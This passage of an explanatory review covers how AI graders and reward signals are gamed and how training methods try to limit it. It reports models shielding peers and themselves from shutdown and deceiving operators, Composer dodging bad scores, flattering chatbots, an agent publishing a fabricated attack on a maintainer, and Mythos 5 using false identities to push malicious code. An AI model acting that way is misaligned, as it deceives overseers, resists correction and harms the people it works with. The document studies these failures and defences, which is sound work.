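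A stricter evaluator, which read the full work, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts, still made many errors. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work itself contained the evidence of success, the same evaluator accepted no false improvements.

In a third arrangement, the simulated users' results decided which changes to keep, and the loop reached a better final result than the agent that judged itself. This is partly by design, since Park and Choi also measured success by the users' results. The experiment is informative because a careful reader of the agent's work did so badly without those results. The paper is a preliminary draft, its "real world" was also a simulation, and with 54 cycles, the percentages for each arrangement are based on small counts.

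Another approach is to keep the grader but rewrite its instructions. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a program repeatedly revise a rubric by comparing the grader's verdicts with the actual outcomes. In a simulated customer-service task, for example, software could check whether the final database was correct. The researchers then froze the best rubric and tested it on new tasks without giving the grader the true outcomes. The same small model, with 7 billion parameters, served as both agent and grader.

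The share of false passes fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5% with the new one, which matches a fall from nine cases to six out of 52. This is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three runs, and the new one was right each time. If the rubrics were equally accurate, there would still be a one in four chance that the same rubric was right on all three, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. In a shopping task, the new rubric ranked results somewhat better (its rank correlation with the true outcomes was 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the generic rubric), but its scores were slightly less accurate.

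### Checks that the grader cannot overrule

Rewriting a grader's instructions can break the grader while improving its score, if nobody checks what the new score means. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running agents that improved their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. One program, meant to bring a grader's ratings of software closer to expert ratings on a five-point scale, replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then produced no usable ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was near the experts' average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program adopted the placeholder as its best version.

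Reference answers caused similar trouble. In one case, a corrupted label led the program to delete correct legal rules because they conflicted with it. In another, an agent found the answers in its environment and scored 100%, when its true success rate was 68%.

In Wahi's remedy, the AI grader advises and simple mechanical rules make the final decision. A proposed change must first pass automatic checks of its form. An AI reviewer can then reject the change, but it cannot approve one that failed those checks. The system then runs the changed prompt and keeps it only if the measured pass rate hasn't dropped. It also tests the prompt on cases withheld from the revision process. A few test cases cannot be solved honestly, so a perfect score reveals cheating.

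This is one engineer's account, based on ten sets of 9 to 100 cases each, and no trial compared agents with and without the extra checks. But it describes failures that a more controlled experiment might never have produced. Wahi also admits that the AI reviewer has the weaknesses of any AI grader. When it rejects a change, the change's author sees the reasons and tries again, and so may learn to satisfy the reviewer without solving the problem.

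The rubric for software quality went through six rounds of rewriting, which soon stopped helping. The only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the grader had to write its output. Quinn and colleagues had better evidence to guide their revisions because software could determine the true outcome of every run. Wahi had human scores for only 15 of the 54 collections of code. The scores for the other 39 came from a model tuned to agree with the human scores, so the grader was mostly learning to agree with another model.

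Mechanical checks aren't affected by good prose, but they can still be gamed because they measure only what someone thought to include. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI, in which agents repeatedly improved code using the results of running it. No AI grader was involved, yet 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another raised the score that the agent could see without improving performance on the real task.

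Some newer graders can gather their own evidence by running code, searching for sources or inspecting the files that an agent claims to have changed (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*). Others revise their rubrics during training to catch new ways of gaming them. Park and Choi's results suggest that gathering evidence matters more than revising rubrics when success depends on something outside the text. For example, even a grader with a better rubric can't tell whether a booking exists unless it can check the booking system.

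### When a low grade has consequences

Many human raters avoid giving a bad rating that would hurt someone, even when nobody can retaliate. In 2026 a few researchers examined whether AI graders do the same. The evidence is still limited and uneven in quality.

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test. They collected 1,520 answers, some safe, some subtly or overtly harmful, and some plain refusals. Three open-weight models graded each answer several times. Sometimes the grader received only a neutral instruction. Other times it was also told that low scores would get the graded model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently removed, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

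The effect was clearest in subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows the share of these answers that each grader labeled unsafe.

| Grader | Neutral | Retraining | Removal | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

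Every grader became more lenient under every warning, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. Two of the graders have identical figures in three columns, which may be a coincidence or an error. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of wider release to make graders stricter, since more people would be at risk. But a grader that avoids harming the model might also avoid blocking its wider release.

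The effect nearly disappears on WildGuard, the second collection of prompts. Averaged over all types of answer, the share called unsafe fell by 2.7 points on HarmBench and about half a point on WildGuard. The paper counts 58 of 72 comparisons across the two collections as lenient, but its detailed results show that the share fell in 46, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16.

A third collection contains ordinary questions, which a model has no good reason to refuse. DeepSeek-V3 faulted 55% of refusals under the neutral instruction, 64% when told that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, and 66% when told they would lead to its removal. If these consequences had made the grader more lenient, it should have faulted fewer refusals.

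The experiment also had no control sentence that was similar to the warnings in length and urgency but didn't mention the model's fate. Each warning, unlike the neutral instruction, began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". Some of the shift may be a response to added urgent text, whatever it says.

Gupta and colleagues searched one grader's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the warning into account, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a grader's reasoning will not reveal the bias. However, their search terms included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so the search itself may have failed.

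In a second line of work, the grader has a history with the system it judges. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. In one scenario, the model had to grade another AI agent on its financial results. The company's guidelines called for a C, and a C meant the agent would be shut down. The models sometimes gave a higher grade than the guidelines allowed, although nobody had asked them to protect the agent. They also sometimes deceived their operators or interfered with the shutdown in other ways.

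*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history. Most trends went the same way as in the original. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Models protected agents with a record of good cooperation the most. They also favoured agents that had been uncooperative, so the favouritism does not seem to be due only to good records, which might raise a grade even without a threat.

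In the replication, the researchers then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how far the grader went to protect the person versus the agent. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and is consistent with a more general reluctance to cause harm, which the models may have learned from human writing. However, with 50 runs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to about 20 points.

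The source of the leniency is unclear. Gupta and colleagues speculate that training on human preferences teaches models to avoid conflict. The replication partly tested this by following one 7-billion-parameter model through its later training. The combined rate of protective behaviour was 16.3% before preference training, 17.5% after it and 15.1% in the final version. Preference training did not create the tendency in that model, though the measure covered several behaviours besides generous grading.

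Some models, especially the two from Anthropic, sometimes refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. If a pipeline discards ungraded answers, such refusals can inflate the remaining grades, much as happened on eBay when dissatisfied buyers left no rating.

Fear of retaliation, by contrast, has no obvious counterpart when one model grades another. This is less clear when a model grades itself, because a low grade may lead to its own retraining. Potter and colleagues found that all eight models also acted to preserve themselves.

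To keep a rating's consequences from swaying an AI grader, a developer can leave them out of its instructions. Labour marketplaces lack this remedy because employers already know that a bad rating hurts the worker. The developer can also have the grader judge the same answer with and without information about the consequences, and see whether the verdict changes. Withholding this information is harder when the grader is an agent with access to files and memory. In one version of Potter and colleagues' experiment, the grader came across its history with the other agent in a company file while doing its work.

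## Reports from deployed AI systems

Companies that run chatbots and coding tools train them on the reactions of real customers, whereas the experiments used simulated users. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described the results.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

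OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals, for example for correctness, helpfulness and safety. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the chatbot's memory of its users and its use of more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

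A signal that is useful in small amounts can have this effect once it carries enough weight. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. The primary signal scores a candid answer two points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering one three points higher. The candid answer leads by 1.5 points if user ratings make up 10% of the total score, but the flattering answer leads if they make up more than 40%.

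OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a live comparison (an A/B test), the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such comparisons count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same kind of reaction that had trained it. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the comparison.

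Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

How much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI calls its assessment early and says that each of several changes may have played a part. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Training one version without the thumbs signal and another without the other changes would help separate the causes, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. The case is therefore much better evidence that a sycophantic model can get good user ratings than that training on user ratings made the model sycophantic. It also provides little evidence about whether the distortion grows from one version to the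 next, because OpenAI restored the old model within days.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people come to regret flattery. But Carroll and colleagues showed that optimizing over a longer horizon can also give a system an incentive to change what people want. A user who depends on validation may report being satisfied for years.

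The second account focuses on how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. The company committed to testing for sycophancy and to letting behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It did not reject thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it describes as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Hearts at Meta

Unlike OpenAI's account, Meta's experiment with heart emojis includes a controlled comparison. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, then randomly assigned users to them.

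| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users of the first version left only about 1,000 hearts in a million prompts, but the 28% increase is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, even though one user can leave many hearts.

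Helpfulness fell by 16% in the third version, but percentages describe this kind of score poorly because it has no natural zero. The score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, so the formula that Ouyang and colleagues used can convert a difference in scores into how often annotators would prefer one answer to another. If the gap of 0.25 points were the same for every prompt, they would prefer the first version's answer to the third's about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss.

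People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a new farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user said they were having a bad day, an answer that ended by asking what was on their mind scored lower than one that ended with a list of resources.

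The chatbot changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful. Heart reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for improving style.

They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of answers that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. But people who enjoy chatbots may both leave hearts and return, in which case training a chatbot to collect more hearts might not make anyone more likely to return. Returning also doesn't show that the conversations benefited the person.

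Han and colleagues also suggest using predicted hearts to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts, so Meta could use them to block a version that users would like less. Han and colleagues add that helpfulness, factuality and safety need separate checks, as the GPT-4o case illustrates. A release rule based only on predicted hearts would tend to block an update that made a chatbot less flattering.

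The ten earlier versions were not trained to earn hearts. In the two versions that were, the average prediction rose by about 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Gaming, chance or the prompts used for the predictions might explain the difference.

Because Meta assigned real users at random, this experiment is the best evidence that training on user reactions causes a deployed chatbot to game them. But Han and colleagues ran only one round of training and did not train another version on the hearts that the cheerful chatbot had collected, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would have grown.

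### A coding model retrained every few hours

Cursor has gone through the cycle many more times. Jackson and colleagues described its method in a post that AI Beat covered in *The agent learns to dodge* (March 2026). Each cycle uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's work with Composer, Cursor's coding model, and the company tests every new version before deploying it.

In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Code that remains in place is better evidence of quality than a heart, because programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work, but it is weaker evidence when faults are hard to see, as in the programs that misled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

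Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. It issued invalid commands, which kept its failures out of the training data, and it responded to risky requests with clarifying questions. The questions worked because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written.

Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% chance that the edit will last, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. A model that attempts all of them produces 65 lasting edits per 100 requests. A model that asks questions about the hard ones instead of editing produces only 45, but the share of its edits that last is 90% rather than 65%. Anyone tracking only that share would see a large improvement. Cursor noticed the problem because it also tracked how often Composer made edits. That rate was falling steeply, and Cursor then changed the reward.

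Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is easier to catch in live training than in a simulation, because users who are trying to get work done won't tolerate it, so each attempt serves as a bug report. This is plausible for a coding tool, whose users find out fairly soon whether the program runs. It is less plausible for flattery, because most people do not report it as a fault, and users in OpenAI's A/B test seem to have liked the flattering model.

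Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That is true by definition, but the difficulty is whether the reward captures what users want, and in both of their examples it didn't.

### Choosing which votes count

Developers can also influence ratings by deciding which ones the public sees. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula like the one Ouyang and colleagues applied to annotators' choices converts the votes into a score for each model. A high rank brings publicity, and a developer with several candidate models may release the one that scored best.

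Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million votes on 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased models under false names and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 such models on the leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The conference version adds that the one Meta made public entered in second place. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they disclose this in the paper.

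Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. In Singh and colleagues' own tests, a model's score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. If a company entered 27 identical models, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the models' true level. To show that this could happen, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

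LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlap, so their scores do not conflict. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company allowed to pick between two noisy scores will pick the higher one.

LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues found a much larger gain in simulations, but it is hard to rely on. They report about 100 points for ten models in one place and about 50 points for 20 models in another, and the result depends on how much they assumed the models would differ.

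New votes correct for luck, but not for voters liking a model for the wrong reasons. If one of 27 versions wins votes through charm, it will keep winning them after release. LMArena considers it a benefit that companies can use the leaderboard to find their best models, but it is a benefit only if voters reward quality rather than charm.

In a statement reproduced on Willison's weblog (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

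Private testing also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 30% between them. As the researchers increased the share of such data in a small model's training, its win rate on similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI grader judged this test, so it doesn't establish that human voters would agree. Still, one would expect this uneven improvement if a company can train for the leaderboard specifically.

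The operators have since changed several rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025), the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until enough new votes have come in. LMArena also promises a public list of retired models. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), published under the organisation's new name, Arena, lets developers publish a score before a model's general release. They must confirm in writing that they will release an identical model, and keep it available for at least 30 days.

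These rules deal with luck and with the substitution of one model for another, but developers can still choose among private versions. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, they may test several unreleased versions and withdraw them during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score and to limit the number of versions, and suggested a cap of three at a time. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models, so one month's votes and prompts can influence the models entered the next month.

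A scoring rule can be open to gaming even when nobody chooses between versions. Arena also ranks agents, and one of its measures recorded whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that was right the first time received no credit. At the end of September 2026, Arena changed the measure to judge every turn it could. There is no sign that any developer exploited the original measure, but a company that trained on such a measure could have taught its model to make easily fixed mistakes.

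### Agents that attack or press a reviewer

The reports described so far involve pleasing raters, hiding failures or selecting scores. Since early 2026, other reports have described AI agents pressuring people who obstructed them.

The best-documented case concerns matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Its volunteer maintainers act as raters because they decide which proposed changes to accept. In February 2026, one of the maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it, so he based his decision on who had submitted the code, not on its quality.

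The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words about the maintainer, Shambaugh. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), it had searched his past contributions and looked online for personal information about him. The article accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as facts. This counts as retaliation, but unlike a seller on eBay, the agent had no score to lower and attacked his reputation instead.

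It is less clear who was responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up agents on their own computers, and at first nobody knew who operated it. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh reconstructed its activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. That pattern makes it unlikely that a person did the work by hand, but the operator could still have given a brief instruction at the crucial moment.

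The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a kind of social experiment. They said they had mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, had told it to answer comments without consulting them, and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. After the complaints began, they told it to act more professionally. In his post on this account, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He considers the evidence on each side carefully, but these are the personal estimates of the person attacked, and much of the evidence comes from an anonymous operator.

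The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, and to push back against bullying by humans or AI. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its few rules was against being unpleasant. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

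An agent that writes notes for its later sessions can change its behaviour without any change to the underlying model, which matters for the feedback loop. In a second article, the agent listed what it had learned from the episode, including that it should fight back. If an attack had got its code accepted and it had recorded that in its notes, it might have attacked the next maintainer sooner. But Shambaugh did not give way, the agent apologised, and he reports no further attacks by it.

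A failed attack could still affect later ratings if other maintainers read about it and began to accept doubtful code to avoid trouble. In the earlier models' terms, the attack would have raised the reflected cost of a rejection. Shambaugh believes a similar attack would work today against the right person, such as someone with a secret. He gives no example of a maintainer who has become more lenient.

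The second case comes from an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 122 safety test runs in which agents tried to solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual filters against misuse, took the other two.

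In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project to solve its challenge. Scientific American reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

This pressure was meant to obtain a favourable decision, and no earlier rejection had provoked it. The maintainer's approval was only a step towards solving the challenge, not the score on which AISI was judging the agent. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, its mistake was dangerous but doesn't show that it would knowingly deceive a real person to win approval.

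In a third case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators inferred the agents were trying to find out how their scorer worked.

None of these reports shows a system that learned in training to retaliate because retaliation had worked. That would require pressure on a rater to produce a better rating, training to reward the behaviour that produced it, and a later version to do it more often. The two maintainers refused, and the Hugging Face agents were investigating a scorer, not intimidating a person. The reports also don't trace any of these actions to a particular reward in earlier training, so they don't rule out that training contributed in some other way.

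According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate how the motives behind the worst ones arose from training and deployment. Companies with complete training records could search them for runs in which an agent pressured a person, and check whether those runs earned higher rewards than similar runs without such pressure.

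## Tests of training methods that limit influence on the rater

OpenAI and Cursor each changed their training after noticing that a model had gamed its ratings. Researchers have also tested methods that rely less on someone noticing, because they remove some of the reward for influencing a rater. Nearly all of these tests took place in simulations, where researchers knew how good each action really was and could compare that with its rating.

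### Rating an action other than the one taken

In ordinary training, a system acts and then receives a rating for that action. If the action interferes with the rating, the system gets credit for the interference. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a way to prevent this. In each situation, the policy draws two actions independently. The system carries out one of them, the supervisor rates the other, and training makes the rated action more or less likely. The supervisor judges the action's overall consequences, so training can ignore all later ratings.

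Suppose a household robot can tidy a room, which deserves a rating of 2, or shake the device that stores its ratings. Shaking deserves 0, but it adds 10 to the next rating the device records. The robot currently does each half the time.

| | Recorded rating for tidying | Recorded rating for shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 10 |
| Decoupled, when the robot tidies | 2 | 0 |
| Decoupled, when the robot shakes the device | 12 | 10 |
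| Decoupled, average | 7 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours shaking the device. Under decoupled approval, the extra 10 points go to whichever action the supervisor happens to be rating, so tidying keeps its two-point lead over shaking.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever interference adds the same amount to every rating in a given situation. Let δ(k) be the true rating of action k, c the added amount and π(k) the probability of choosing k. The average change to the policy is proportional to

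E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)],

where ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The last term splits into two factors because c depends on the action taken, which the policy draws independently of k. The second factor is zero, since the probabilities must always add up to one, and so the interference drops out.

The proof doesn't cover an action that raises only its own ratings. If shaking the device added 10 to ratings of shaking and nothing to ratings of tidying, the average rating of shaking would be 10 times the probability of shaking, which exceeds 2 once the robot shakes the device more than a fifth of the time. Persuasion often works like this. The conspiracy theories that converted Bob raised his ratings of conspiracy theories, not of everything he saw. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many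 real settings, but suspect that the method may still work while such actions are rare.

The tests used a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent gathers apples. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change a rating by pushing or throwing the blocks. The table shows results for Q-learning and for policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probability of each action directly.

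| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, supervisor rates the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients, supervisor rates the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with ratings stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from having a supervisor judge each action's overall consequences and ignoring later ratings. Decoupling then removed between half and two-thirds of the remaining tampering. The agent whose ratings were out of reach still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, so the better of the decoupled agents had little room to improve on this measure.

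The agent performed only slightly worse, with a true score about 7% below that of the agent with secure ratings. But the supervisor was a neural network that had already learned from the true scores, and it rated actions over roughly 100 million steps. People would be slower and less accurate, and they would have to judge actions whose results they never saw.

For a chatbot, decoupling would protect the record of a rating better than it would protect the rater's judgment. The rater has to read an answer to rate it, so any flattery in the answer can still sway them.

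### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Some ways of gaming a rating take several steps, with an early action that makes a later reward easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method for preventing this with language models. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …,

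where r_i is the reward at step i and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. MONA instead maximises

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

In one test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught Gemini to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. These programs received high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, Gemini received lower rewards and wrote better programs, even though both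 methods used the same reward for each step.

In another test, the model had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

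After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never incurred the penalty. In one example, it described identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

The penalty may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through the tone of the text. They think the model tended to avoid the subject even before training.

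The third test used a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. If the intended route took 10 steps, it would earn 0.9 points, while a 30-step route that blocked the camera would earn 1.7. Agents that counted rewards over enough steps blocked the camera, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

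Farquhar and colleagues also tried to show the effect in a series of auctions, where they expected ordinary training to make bidders collude. The bidders explored several ways of colluding but settled on none, so the comparison with MONA was inconclusive.

How much MONA reduces performance depends on how accurate the overseer's forecasts are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect forecasts would lead to the best possible policy. In the grid, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task when forecasts were very inaccurate, and a longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera. MONA would also tend to miss good strategies that no overseer could recognise in advance, such as the move that surprised experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose gaming they think developers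 can still detect and correct.

MONA does not discourage flattery that earns a good rating immediately. Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a problem it can't solve, and they show that the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what an action will achieve. MONA should remove any reward for intimidating a rater now to get better ratings later, but none of their tests included a rater who could be intimidated.

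### Ratings given after the consequences

A system can easily distort a rater's forecast of an outcome when it is also the rater's main source of information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore had raters wait until they knew the outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate the consequences so that people aren't exposed to real harm.

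Researchers trained a chatbot to help simulated customers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The value of the customer's choice was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable option cost $400 gave a value of 0.8.

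When customers rated the chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the value of their choices fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When customers rated it only after learning whether the product was suitable, both satisfaction and value rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

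| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a developer who compared them by those ratings would have had no reason to reject the one that misled users.

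In the study, real people benefited from the method, but a language model supplied all the ratings used in training. The products were also imaginary, and the outcome was a simple fact that buyers learned within minutes. The consequences of advice about a career or a marriage take longer to appear and are harder to simulate. The gain on a general test of sycophancy was also small. The original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.667 after hindsight training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings (lower is better).

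Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes don't give the chatbot an incentive to distort anything, because its answers don't affect how the simulator models the product. They are right about the incentive, but a simulator that leaves out a harm will still reward advice that causes it. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, for example, simulated users who took up online bingo always enjoyed it, so hindsight ratings would have favoured the bad advice.

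Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight ratings for a different reason. In a variant of their loan test, they made the forecast for each rewritten application by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and observing the result. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy responded to that signal. Basing approval on outcomes had restored the multi-step gaming that MONA was meant to prevent.

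The two results are compatible because waiting helps most when time reveals a fact that the system can't influence. The chatbot could not change whether a television had 8K resolution. In the loan test, the summary could influence the decision that produced its reward. Ratings after a therapy session or a political conversation are closer to the loan test, because users' later opinion of the outcome depends partly on the conversation.

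### Ignoring or penalising changes in the user

A system can also change what people want without making a false claim. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system as though its actions could not affect users' preferences. They call something delicate if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to manipulate harmfully. Their objective scores an action a by

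U(a, Z₀),

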